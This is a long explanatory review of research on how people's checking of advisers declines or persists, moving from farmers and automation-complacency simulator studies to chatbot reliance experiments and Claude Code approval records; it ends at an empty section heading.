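People can also fail to learn from fairly clear results. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied seaweed farmers in Nusa Penida, Indonesia, who tie pieces of seaweed, called pods, to lines in shallow water. The farmers had grown seaweed for 18 years on average, and a crop takes 35 to 40 days, so they had seen many harvests. Nearly all could state the distance between their lines, but 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess what size was best.

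The researchers ran trials on 117 farmers' own plots. For 65 farmers, they sorted the farmer's usual pods into small, medium and large and planted each group on separate lines. For the other 52, they planted pods of set weights across a wider range. The typical farmer in the first group could have earned about 7% more by always using the best of the sizes he already planted. In the second group, the potential gain was about 38%. Most farmers had a clear opinion about the distance between pods, however, and the distance they used was already close to the best.

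The farmers were there for the planting and could see all the measurements, but they hardly changed their pod sizes afterwards. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table of his own results, showing which size had earned him the most. When the researchers returned about two months later, farmers had changed their methods.

Hanna and colleagues explain this with a model in which attention takes effort. A farmer who thinks pod size is unimportant does not track it, so he never notices the evidence that it matters. His belief therefore survives any number of harvests, and the resulting loss can be far greater than the effort he saved. The study measured farming methods and did not cover trust in an adviser. But someone who does not track an adviser's mistakes by topic may likewise never notice where it is weak.

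### Too little trust as well as too much

Farmers in Tanzania trusted good fertiliser too little, and they did not learn otherwise from their harvests. Poor feedback therefore does not always lead people to trust their advisers too much.

Bold and colleagues found both mistakes when they used their trial results to simulate how farmers learn. After five harvests, 12.5% of the simulated farmers were willing to pay the market price for urea. Nearly two-thirds of those had urea too weak to be profitable and had been misled by lucky harvests. Simulated farmers with full-strength urea made the opposite mistake. They would have paid 55% more than the market price if they had known its quality, but they needed five harvests before they were willing, on average, to pay even the market price.

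Noisy feedback does not by itself predict over-reliance. Whether people go on trusting advice too much or too little also depends on what they believed to begin with and what they blame when things go wrong. Farmers will distrust a good dealer if they blame the fertiliser for every poor crop, and will keep trusting a bad one if they blame the rain. In Gujarat, cotton growers came to trust a phone service although researchers could detect no gain in their yields.

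Distrust may be the harder mistake to correct, because a farmer who refuses to buy fertiliser gets no fertilised harvests of her own to learn from. Around 40% of the farmers in the *Restoring Trust* trial had never bought fertiliser. In *Underconfidence and the low-experimentation trap*, Tyack, Arouna and colleagues (2025) found that misplaced confidence strongly predicted how willing 1,957 farmers in West Africa were to experiment with drought-resistant crops.

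### AI advice with slow or unclear results

Applying these findings to AI users is an inference, and it is strongest for advice whose results come late. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a contract may not learn that a clause is faulty until there is a dispute, and someone who asks how to invest a pension may wait decades for the result. Other results come sooner but have many causes. If a shop's sales rise after it adopts a price suggested by a chatbot, the reason may be that a competitor has closed. Some results are never seen at all. A manager who follows a chatbot's advice on whom to hire doesn't find out how the rejected candidates would have done.

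Health advice often has the same problem. Many minor illnesses get better without treatment, so people can credit a chatbot for a useless remedy, and they can also blame it unfairly. Norton cites research by Adhvaryu in Tanzania, where doctors' misdiagnoses of malaria made it harder for people to learn whether a malaria drug worked. A patient who never had malaria may stay ill after taking a good drug and conclude that it was fake.

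Users will usually learn more about advice of this kind by testing it directly than by waiting for the outcome. The laboratories in Tanzania, for example, could judge the urea without considering the weather.

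## Which patterns of success and failure end checking?

Wu came to follow his chatbot completely after a year of mostly good answers. People often explain cases like his by saying that intermittent reliability wears checking down, because a user who usually gets away with not checking gradually gives it up. But an adviser can be right only some of the time in very different ways:

- *Frequent visible errors.* A pest-alert service is wrong one week in three, and the farmer finds out each time by walking her field.
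- *Good and bad spells.* A chatbot answers well all spring, badly for a month after an update, and then well again.
- *Rare errors after long clean runs.* A chatbot gives a hundred good answers and then recommends a herbicide that kills the crop.
- *Errors the user never sees.* A recommended dose costs the farmer a tenth of her harvest every year, and she blames the rain.

Most of the evidence on these patterns comes from volunteers who ran simulated machines or pressed buttons for small sums, so applying it to farmers or chatbot users is an inference.

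### Steady and changing reliability in a flight simulator

Aviation psychologists call it *automation complacency* when people monitor an automated system less than its error rate warrants and so miss its failures. NASA's database of aircraft incidents had a code for complacency before *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported what it called the first experimental evidence of the effects of complacency. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on the main experiment, gives more detail.

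Twenty-four adults flew a simple simulated aircraft on a computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. They also had four gauges to watch. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer drifted from the middle of its gauge. Usually an automated system detected the drift, lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the drift and press a key. If the participant missed it too, the fault corrected itself ten seconds after it began.

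| Group | Faults the automation caught, out of 16 | Faults left for the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9, alternating every ten minutes | 2 and 7, alternating |

Each participant completed twelve ten-minute blocks over four sessions. The researchers told participants beforehand that the automation was not completely reliable and needed supervision, but also told them to focus on the other two tasks.

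In the first block, people whose automation had constant reliability caught about as many of its misses as people whose automation had variable reliability. After that, the variable group did significantly better in every block. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. The 1993 article, which adds a second experiment and covers 40 people in all, reports a substantial gap after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable.

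These results contradict the simple claim. Everyone in the main experiment had a machine that failed intermittently, at unpredictable moments. People kept monitoring it well when its failure rate kept changing, but monitored it poorly when the rate stayed the same. The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and keep that view if the device continues to behave the same way.

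The experiment measured how many failures people caught, which shows only indirectly how closely they watched. But the groups had been equally good at spotting faults without automation. They also steered and managed fuel equally well throughout, so the variable group did not fly worse because it monitored better. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of this field, gives attention the central role. That fits the result for people with only one task, who could watch the gauges without neglecting anything else.

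Missed failures were also hard to notice afterwards, because the green light stayed on and the pointer soon returned to the middle. Someone who looked away therefore learned less about how often the automation failed, much like the user in the worked example who stops checking. For the last two blocks, the researchers switched the automation off without warning, so it missed all 16 faults. People used to constant reliability then improved, but still caught fewer faults than the variable group.

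A chatbot whose quality rises and falls might keep its users alert in the same way, but each period of high or low reliability in the simulator lasted only ten minutes. A user whose chatbot answers well for six months has in effect had constant reliability, and may have stopped checking before the answers get worse. Parasuraman's team did not test periods of different lengths.

### When errors are frequent

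Parasuraman's team found little sign that frequent errors keep people watching. People whose automation missed seven of 16 faults did not monitor it significantly better than people whose automation missed two. But each group probably had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference. May and colleagues, also in 1993, found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who monitored without automation.

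Frequent errors can also end checking by leading people to ignore the advice altogether. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people who get many false alarms begin to ignore the alarm system. This is a particular risk with warnings about uncommon events. Suppose a pest-alert service catches 95% of outbreaks and gives a false alarm in 5% of weeks without one. If outbreaks come in one week out of 50, 72% of its alerts will be false. A farmer who walked her field after each alert would usually find nothing, and she might reasonably stop walking the field and stop reading the alerts.

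She would then be like the Tanzanian farmers who avoided good fertiliser. She would have stopped checking without over-relying on the service, and she would miss outbreaks she could have caught. Researchers who counted only her checks could not tell her apart from someone who trusted the service completely.

### One failure after a long clean run

In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman had an automated system fail only once in a session. People who were busy with several tasks were more likely to miss the failure late in the session than early on.

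In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching its displays for failures. They also tested whether people would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. People monitored much worse when the automation was about as reliable as real equipment. They also monitored worse as they gained experience and when the displays were harder to interpret. As reliability rose, trust increased and monitoring declined. In the dissertation behind the article, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) adds that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often monitored worse overall. Bailey and Scerbo measured trust and monitoring separately, which few farm researchers do.

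Other researchers have linked very reliable systems to complacency, including Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) and Bagheri and Jamieson (2004). Bagheri and Jamieson found complacency especially when people had no explanation for how the system behaved.

A German experiment fits this pattern less well. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, trained 88 engineering students to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault and offered to repair it. The readings needed to confirm the diagnosis were hidden, and students had to click on each one to see it for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore record what each student checked, whereas researchers in the flight simulator studies had to infer checking from the failures people caught.

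One group of 22 students received 20 correct diagnoses in a row from an aid over two hours. They opened 92% of the necessary readings on average, with no significant fall over time. The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and three of them accepted it. Another group of 22 received the wrong diagnosis after only five correct ones, and six accepted it. With so few students, that difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a longer run of correct diagnoses leads to more over-reliance.

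These students had reasons to keep checking that a chatbot user usually lacks. They had spent two days learning to diagnose faults themselves, the researchers had told them always to cross-check the aid, and most checks took a few clicks. A chatbot user usually has no such training and sees only a line of small type as a warning. Both get a prompt to check when an answer appears and they have to accept or reject it, but people watching gauges don't.

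Checks that took more effort did decline in an earlier experiment by the same team. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that students working with an automated aid gradually opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but kept opening more than 90% of the essential ones. For the hardest faults, a full check meant adjusting the system and seeing how it responded, and students with the most automated aid often skipped that step. Part of the fall in checking was therefore efficient, because the students had learned which readings they could do without, but skipping the slow checks on hard faults was more dangerous.

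### Looking without seeing

Counting clicks can overstate how much people check. In Manzey and colleagues' earlier experiment, 18 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual.

Reichenbach and her colleagues questioned their students immediately after the wrong diagnosis. Eleven had accepted it, and six of those had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but only one of them could correctly report what the readings showed, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway. Three remembered the flow of nitrogen as normal when it had been much too low, so they were still opening the readings but no longer taking them in.

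Under the rule for when checking is worthwhile, such a check still takes effort c, but d, the chance of catching an error, has fallen towards zero. A chatbot user who opens each cited document but only glances at its title could be doing the same thing, though that is an inference.

### Why rare errors carry too little weight

The user in the worked example stopped after 16 clean checks because her estimate of the error rate had fallen far enough. Real people may stop sooner, because they tend to give too little weight to a small chance of a large loss when they learn the odds from outcomes, which psychologists call *decisions from experience*. When people read the odds instead, in *decisions from description*, they tend to give that chance too much weight.

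One explanation is that people rely on a few past occasions. If an adviser is wrong one time in ten, a user who thinks back over five answers has a 59% chance of recalling no errors. In *Click Or Skip*, Roth, Wänke and Erev turned this idea into a model they call the naïve sampler. In each round, the simulated person recalls one to nine past rounds at random and picks whichever choice would have paid more on average in those rounds.

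They tested it in four experiments on checking. In each of the first three, 48 people played 100 rounds, pressing either "Check" or "Continue" each time. Nobody told the players the payoffs, but after every round they saw what both choices would have earned. A point was worth about half a US cent.

The first experiment imitated an online contract that occasionally contains a hidden charge. Continuing without checking earned 2 points nine times in ten and lost 11 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.7. Checking cost 1 point but cancelled the charge, so a round with checking earned 1 point or lost 1, for an average of 0.8. In the rule's terms, p × d × L was 0.1 × 1 × 11, or 1.1, slightly more than the cost of 1. Checking was worthwhile on average, but it lowered the payoff in nine rounds out of ten.

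In the first round, 71% of people checked. That fell to 54% in the second round and 23% in the third. By then, there was an 81% chance that a player had seen no hidden charge in the first two rounds, so checking looked like a waste of a point. Over all 100 rounds, people checked 41% of the time, compared with the 34% the naïve sampler had predicted, though individuals differed a great deal.

The next two experiments reversed the odds, so that checking usually gained a little and occasionally lost a lot. One imitated reading a text message while driving. Checking the message earned 1 point nine times in ten and lost 10 points otherwise, while ignoring it always earned zero. In the other, a buyer who kept looking after finding a good deal could lose it. People checked too much in both, so learning from outcomes leads people towards whichever choice has usually been better, which is sometimes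 to keep checking.

The fourth experiment offered 40 people a gamble that won 10 points one time in ten and lost 1 point otherwise. Players could take the gamble, decline it and score zero, or pay a small fee to find out first whether it would win. Checking earned the most points on average, but in any single round, one of the two choices that skipped checking would have earned more because it avoided the fee. The researchers then raised the average payoff from checking by the same amount in two ways. One version cut the fee to a fifth of its original size, and the other kept the fee but added a bonus of 0.4 points for checking, which made checking the best choice in three rounds out of four.

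| Problem | Best average payoff without checking | Average payoff from checking | Rounds in which checking was best | How often people checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden charge | 0.7 | 0.8 | 10% | 41% |
| Text message while driving | 0 | −0.1 | 90% | 64% |
| Good deal that may vanish | 2.0 | 1.9 | 90% | 64% |
| Long shot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% | 18% |
| Long shot, lower fee | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 27% |
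| Long shot, bonus for checking | 0.1 | 0.9 | 75% | 60% |

The stakes in the hidden-charge problem were tiny. Over 100 rounds, someone who never checked would have lost about ten points, or five cents, compared with someone who always did. But people checked far less in the long-shot problem, where the gain from checking was at least four times as large, so small stakes can't be the whole explanation. How often checking was the best choice predicted people's behaviour much better than the average gain from checking did.

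This suggests that people may stop checking an adviser because it is usually right. If a chatbot is right 97% of the time, a check that takes any effort will be a small waste on 97 occasions out of 100, however much it saves on the other three. Unlike most people who use advice, the players saw what they had missed even when they skipped a check. A farmer who skips a check may never find out, so rare errors could affect her decisions even less than they affected the players'. Roth and colleagues point out that their players faced one simple problem repeatedly, with immediate and complete feedback, which is unusual outside a laboratory.

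### Does the reward come from asking or from checking?

The partial reinforcement effect, an old finding in the psychology of learning, might seem to predict the opposite. An animal that has received food for only some of its lever presses keeps pressing longer after the food stops than one that has received food for every press. People often use this effect to explain why gamblers keep playing slot machines. By analogy, people should be very persistent in using an adviser that is only sometimes right.

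People are rewarded for asking an adviser when the answer is good, and for checking the answer when they catch an error. If the adviser is right nine times in ten, asking is therefore rewarded nine times as often as checking.

If the analogy holds, occasional failures would make people keep asking for advice. A farmer used to a few poor answers would put up with several more before giving up on a chatbot that has become worse. Occasionally catching an error would likewise make people keep checking. If one in ten of a farmer's checks has found an error, there is a 35% chance that the next ten will find none even if nothing has changed, so ten clean checks give her little reason to stop. If half her checks have found errors, ten clean ones in a row would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand, and she would soon notice that the adviser had improved. The analogy predicts that a user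 whose checks have never caught anything will stop checking, because she has had no reward for it.

This is an inference, because neither Parasuraman's team nor Roth's tested what happened to checking after its rewards stopped. Their results also give reason to be cautious about the analogy. In the hidden-charge problem, checking was rewarded one time in ten and people did too little of it. That is compatible with partial reinforcement, which concerns how long people keep doing something after rewards stop, not how often they do it while occasional rewards continue. The flight simulator result is harder to explain by partial reinforcement. People with less reliable automation had more failures to catch, and each catch brought the pointer straight back to the middle, yet they did not monitor significantly better.

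It is also unclear what counts as a reward. Some people may find it reassuring when a check turns up no error, which would make every check rewarding for them. Roth and colleagues list a soothed conscience among the possible benefits of checking.

### Early errors and late errors

An early failure seems to keep people checking. Half of the students in the spacecraft experiment got a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and after that the aid was right until the end. Among students who worked for the full two hours, Reichenbach and colleagues found that those who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for those who had not, although they did not spend significantly longer checking. When the aid failed at the end, two of the 44 students with an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 without one.

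The students' trust dropped sharply after the early failure and then rose slowly as correct diagnoses accumulated, but they kept checking almost everything. Anyone who surveyed only their trust would have thought the effect of the failure was wearing off.

The worked example offers one reason why timing matters. Suppose two advisers each make one mistake in their first 20 answers, one on the third answer and the other on the eighteenth. If the user checked all 20 answers from each, she would estimate an 8% error rate for both. But she stops checking an adviser if the first 16 answers are all correct, so she misses the later mistake. She catches the early one, and makes 36 checks of that adviser before she stops.

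There is less evidence on late errors. The spacecraft experiment compared an early failure with no failure, and it ended as soon as students had responded to the last wrong diagnosis, so it could not show whether a late failure restores checking. In the flight simulator, the final breakdown only partly restored monitoring. Researchers can stage an early failure during training.

### Errors that leave no sign

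An error that nobody notices gives the user no reason to start checking again. The stopping rule predicts this, and the missed faults in the flight simulator experiment are a partial example. But neither that experiment nor the spacecraft one compared visible errors with equally frequent invisible ones.

Even visible errors may not reveal that an adviser has become worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people used aids that started at 75% or 90% reliability and sometimes lost 5% or 10% without any alert. Small losses are hard to detect by counting errors. Over 100 answers, an aid that is right 90% of the time makes about ten errors, and one that is right 85% of the time makes about 15. If a user sees every error and becomes suspicious at 16, she will wrongly suspect the better aid 4%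 of the time and notice the worse one only 43% of the time.

A second automated aid can reveal errors that the user would otherwise miss, provided it does not fail along with the first. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, a 2025 study of simulated air traffic control, concludes that pairing a simpler aid with a more highly automated one can help when only the more automated aid fails, but can do harm when both fail.

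| Pattern | Predicted effect on checking | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent visible errors | Users keep checking, or abandon the adviser | Mixed. Lower reliability improved monitoring in one experiment but not clearly in another, and false alarms can lead people to ignore warnings |
| Alternating good and bad spells | Checking holds up | Moderate. One small experiment found a large effect, with ten-minute spells and only when people had other tasks |
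| Rare errors after long clean runs | Checking falls, especially when it is costly or people are busy | Fairly strong in laboratories, but trained and warned students kept up cheap checks for two hours |
| Errors the user never sees | Checking falls and does not recover | Weak. The prediction rests mainly on reasoning about feedback |
| One visible error early on | Checking stays higher | Moderate. One experiment with 88 students measured it directly |
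| One visible error late on | Checking recovers, perhaps only partly | Weak. The nearest evidence is a total breakdown in the flight simulator |

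## Do people check AI chatbots less as they use them more?

The ideal study would follow the same people for months, keep the chatbot unchanged and record every answer they checked, but nobody seems to have done this yet. The existing evidence comes from short experiments, surveys of people's habits, and software companies' records of what users click. The most thorough experiments measured reliance and did not allow participants to check anything.

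### An adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an adviser's track record. Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth would be smoother if they were the same size. Participants got about half of the questions right.

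They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, typically for a minute or two each, and answered again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for in each conversation. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant's first answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Some groups saw the correct answer after every conversation (feedback), and others never did.

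| Experiment | People deciding | Feedback | Switched when the adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
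| 4, human adviser | 123 adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

The first two experiments ended with a question the participant was unsure about, which partly explains why so many switched. The third ended with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The AI talked 67% of students out of that correct answer when feedback had confirmed that its four previous answers were right, compared with 21% when feedback had confirmed that they were wrong.

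Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, even after four wrong answers in a row. The gap between 48% for the bad adviser and 38% for the good one could easily be chance, and in the second experiment the two were almost equal, so people probably don't prefer a bad adviser.

The students did resist some of the wrong answers. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, when the AI disagreed with a student during the first four questions, it persuaded the student 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But students who had resisted false arguments were just as easy to persuade at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

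Students' reliance on advice also didn't match their trust in it when they got feedback. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% followed it on the last question. There were only two possible answers, so anyone going by the adviser's record would have picked the other one.

The third experiment also tested hints, which gave the AI's answer in a single line with no argument. Hints persuaded 17% of students overall, compared with 42% for conversations. When students received feedback, hints persuaded 25% of them if the AI had a good record and 6% if it didn't. On the main measure, the benefit of a good record was not significantly smaller for hints than for conversations. Students may have learned how often the source was right, as they might with a weather forecast, without forming a relationship with it.

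### Does trust build up slowly?

Wu only half believed his chatbot at first but came to follow its advice over the course of a year. Jones and colleagues found little sign that reliance grows this way. In their fourth experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation switched to its answer, even though it had no track record yet. After four correct answers, 90% did, which was not a significant rise. Among people whose AI adviser had been wrong half the time, the figure fell to 55%.

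That comparison is complicated because the AI argued for the truth in about 80% of the first conversations but only half of the last ones, and true answers are easier to argue for. When the researchers compared conversations with an even mix of true and false claims, a good record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90%. They had not planned this analysis, and a different version of it fell just short of statistical significance. A good record may therefore add to reliance that was already high.

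These people had probably also used chatbots before the first conversation. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI in the fourth experiment recognised that it was an AI, although the researchers had called it only "an advisor". Their trust in it may have come from years of using other chatbots. The cotton growers in Gujarat had hardly ever had advice by phone, and their trust in it started near zero. Trust may grow slowly among newcomers while experienced users rely heavily on AI from the start, but Jones and colleagues did not compare the two groups.

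Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. But the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and the researchers told them which answer to defend. About half the time, it was the opposite of their own first answer. Their explanations were often poor even when the answer was right, which may be why a good record hardly helped them persuade people. We can't tell from this result whether a farmer would follow a chatbot over an experienced extension agent.

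*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) also found that trust did not build up much within a session. In the study, 300 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. A random half saw a ChatGPT plan for the second and third events, with a reminder that AI can make mistakes. Seeing the plan raised their confidence in the AI for that event. But by the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, they were not significantly more confident in the AI than the people who had seen no AI plans.

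The researchers had secretly deleted three important steps from each AI plan. People who saw the plans put back 18% of the missing steps, while people working alone thought of 25%. In an earlier study by the same team, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's plan, from which the researchers had deleted one step. Of the people who took the advice, 15% included that step in their own plans, compared with 30% of those who declined. That gap could partly reflect differences between the people who chose the advice and those who didn't, but the later study assigned people at random, which rules out this explanation for its result. People with AI advice still wrote more complete plans overall, so the advice was worth taking even though they missed more of the steps it left out.

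Colombatto and colleagues treat a restored step as an indirect sign that someone had checked the advice, since a person could examine every line of a plan and still not think of what was missing. Jones and colleagues' results are even less direct evidence about checking, because they told participants not to look anything up and excluded those who admitted doing so. Someone who would normally have searched the web had to accept the AI's argument or rely on memory. Participants also earned nothing for correct answers and had only five conversations with the AI. The AI was deliberately defending falsehoods, which may be harder or easier to detect than honest errors. The first three experiments used students at one American university. The fourth used adults recruited online but always gave feedback, so the finding that people ignore an adviser's record when they get no feedback comes only from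 students.

### Some people always check and others never do

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded people's checking as it happened. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. People could click a button beside the chatbot to open a web search, or use any other source. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

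Of the 199 people, 82 opened at least one page that was not an AI tool on all six questions, 54 did so on some questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no difference to whether people checked it. Differences between people accounted for about 90% of the variation that the researchers' model left unexplained, so people seem to have come to the study with their own checking habits and kept to them.

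In the model, someone whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation above average had about one-fifteenth the odds of opening a non-AI page compared with someone with average trust. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so checking and finding mistakes may have lowered some people's trust.

Checking did not decline over the six questions. People were about as likely to open outside pages at the end as at the start, although they sent the chatbot fewer messages as they went on, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. Six questions are too few to show much about longer use. The user in the worked example checks 16 answers before she stops, so she too would have checked all six.

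People probably check less in everyday life than they did in the experiment. The search button was easy to see, participants knew software was tracking the pages they visited, and they earned a small bonus for right answers. The researchers also excluded people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished unusually fast. This was a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it may also have removed some who would never have checked.

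The checks also didn't catch many errors. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened more non-AI pages were not significantly more likely to get the question right. The researchers had picked questions on which web sources conflict or give only part of the answer, such as the year internet access first became a human right in any country. In terms of the earlier rule, d was low, and people who skipped the search lost little accuracy.

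### What people say about their checking

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports on a survey of about 1,000 chatbot users, in which 94.7% said they checked answers some of the time, 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. Those who checked mostly looked for more information online, read the sources the chatbot gave, or looked at what other internet users had said. "Some of the time" could mean checking every other answer or checking twice a year, so the survey can't show how often people check.

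*Verification Without Distrust* found no clear evidence that trust reduces checking. In its survey of 153 chatbot users, 67% agreed that they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean that the most trusting users always checked least. The uncertainty range was −0.15 to 0.17, so a modest link in either direction is possible. Excluding five people who gave the same answer to every question changed the correlation to −0.12, which is still too small to distinguish from zero.

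The survey and the browser logs measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The survey used one question for trust and one for checking, and vague or hasty answers to single questions make real relationships look weaker. Most of its respondents were students, many in computing or engineering, and nearly all used chatbots at least weekly. Two opposite effects could also cancel out. People who trust a chatbot may check it less, while people who check often and find few mistakes may come to trust it more. A one-time survey can't separate those effects or show whether anyone's checking has fallen.

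How much checking people report can also depend on how researchers ask. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that shows people warnings as they use chatbots. Participants reported less checking in the week the tool was switched on. In a later survey about using chatbots without the tool, 26 said they now checked more than before the study, 17 about the same and two less. Both sets of answers could be accurate because they cover different periods, but a researcher who had collected only one set would have reached a different conclusion about whether checking was rising or falling than a researcher who had collected only the other.

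Bad experiences may keep people checking. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a survey of the extra work people do to make AI tools usable, found that people who had run into more kinds of trouble checked more. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that evidence of error reduces reliance, but people who check more also find more trouble, which could also explain the survey result.

### Following users for months

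*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German university campus over about six months. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, in that order. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, and the average rating of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 out of 8.

People in the survey do not appear to have dropped other sources as they used AI more, which presumably would have happened if familiarity made them check less. The share who said they approached hard problems by thinking first, then searching the internet, then asking ChatGPT rose from 14% to 39%. Among people who described one of the listed routines that included ChatGPT, 3 of 5 also used the internet in the first wave, 11 of 22 in the second, and 12 of 15 in the third.

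These numbers are very small, and the survey recorded people's routines but not whether they checked ChatGPT's answers. Most of those 12 people searched before they asked ChatGPT, so they had something to compare its answer with. Only three said they asked ChatGPT first and then went to the internet, up from none in the first wave.

Hümmer and colleagues did measure how confident people were that they could prove an answer correct. On the hardest of four maths problems in the last wave, 48% got the right answer. Of those who had used ChatGPT on it, about 83% believed their answer was right and about 69% thought they could prove it. So some people accepted answers they did not think they could prove. The people in the sample changed from wave to wave, and the researchers ran no significance tests and did not independently measure anyone's ability to check answers.

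In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a month-long study of conversations about misinformation, people's agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. But their questioning of it also rose, from 12.8% to 17.7%, before falling to 15.6%. Asking the AI to justify itself doesn't count as checking. Agreeing more often may also have been the right response if the AI was usually correct.

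### What usage records count

Companies that run AI systems can see what large numbers of people do over long periods without surveying them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most relevant records of how people use Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers. An agent carries out actions itself, such as editing files and running commands. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings.

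Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* uses millions of interactions to study, among other things, how much freedom people give agents as they gain experience. The figures here come from jc-aiwiki's summary of the report, *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions or more, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

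A programmer can give fewer approvals and still oversee an AI agent more closely. Someone who lets the agent run, watches what it does, stops it when it goes wrong and tests the finished code does much more checking than someone who approves 100 actions in a row without reading them, even though the log shows no approvals for the first programmer and 100 for the second. Approval often relies on the agent's own description of an action, while running the code produces evidence that does not come from the agent. Approval beforehand is more useful for some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, because testing at the end comes too late.

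The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of oversight than it looks. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once approvals are automatic, the only way to stop the agent is to interrupt it, so some of the added interruptions may just replace refusals. People also interrupt to add a detail or because they have changed their minds. And watching for rare mistakes, as an experienced user does, is a task that volunteers in the flight simulator did badly when they had other tasks.

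A user's approval can also be almost useless as a check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the requests they see, and suggests that reviewing them can become habitual. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether it has, because the rate also depends on how many requests deserve refusal. Assuming users refuse only bad requests, they catch three in four of the bad ones if 4% of all requests deserve refusal, but only three in ten if 10% do. Anthropic thinks most requests are for safe, routine commands, and cited the figure to explain why it made automatic approval the default on most plans.

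That change will make later records harder to interpret, because a user who never opens the settings will look like one who has decided to stop approving actions. When users had to switch automatic approval on, researchers could learn something about their choices, though not always about their trust. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints part of the earlier report, includes Anthropic's caution that some of the shift may come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences as they got to know the product.

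Clicks on sources are a similar kind of record for ordinary chatbots. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study in which people rarely looked at the references beside an answer. ChatGPT's users looked most often, but even they hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. People were still mostly very satisfied with the answers. The study doesn't report whether people's use of references changed with experience.

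Counting clicks on a chatbot's links may miss a good deal of checking. Only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened in Yazan and colleagues' study were links the chatbot had supplied. If the researchers had counted only those clicks, they would have concluded that almost nobody checked, even though 82 of 199 people looked elsewhere on every question. Clicks can also overstate checking, since a person may open a page without reading it.

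### Three reasons checking might seem to fall

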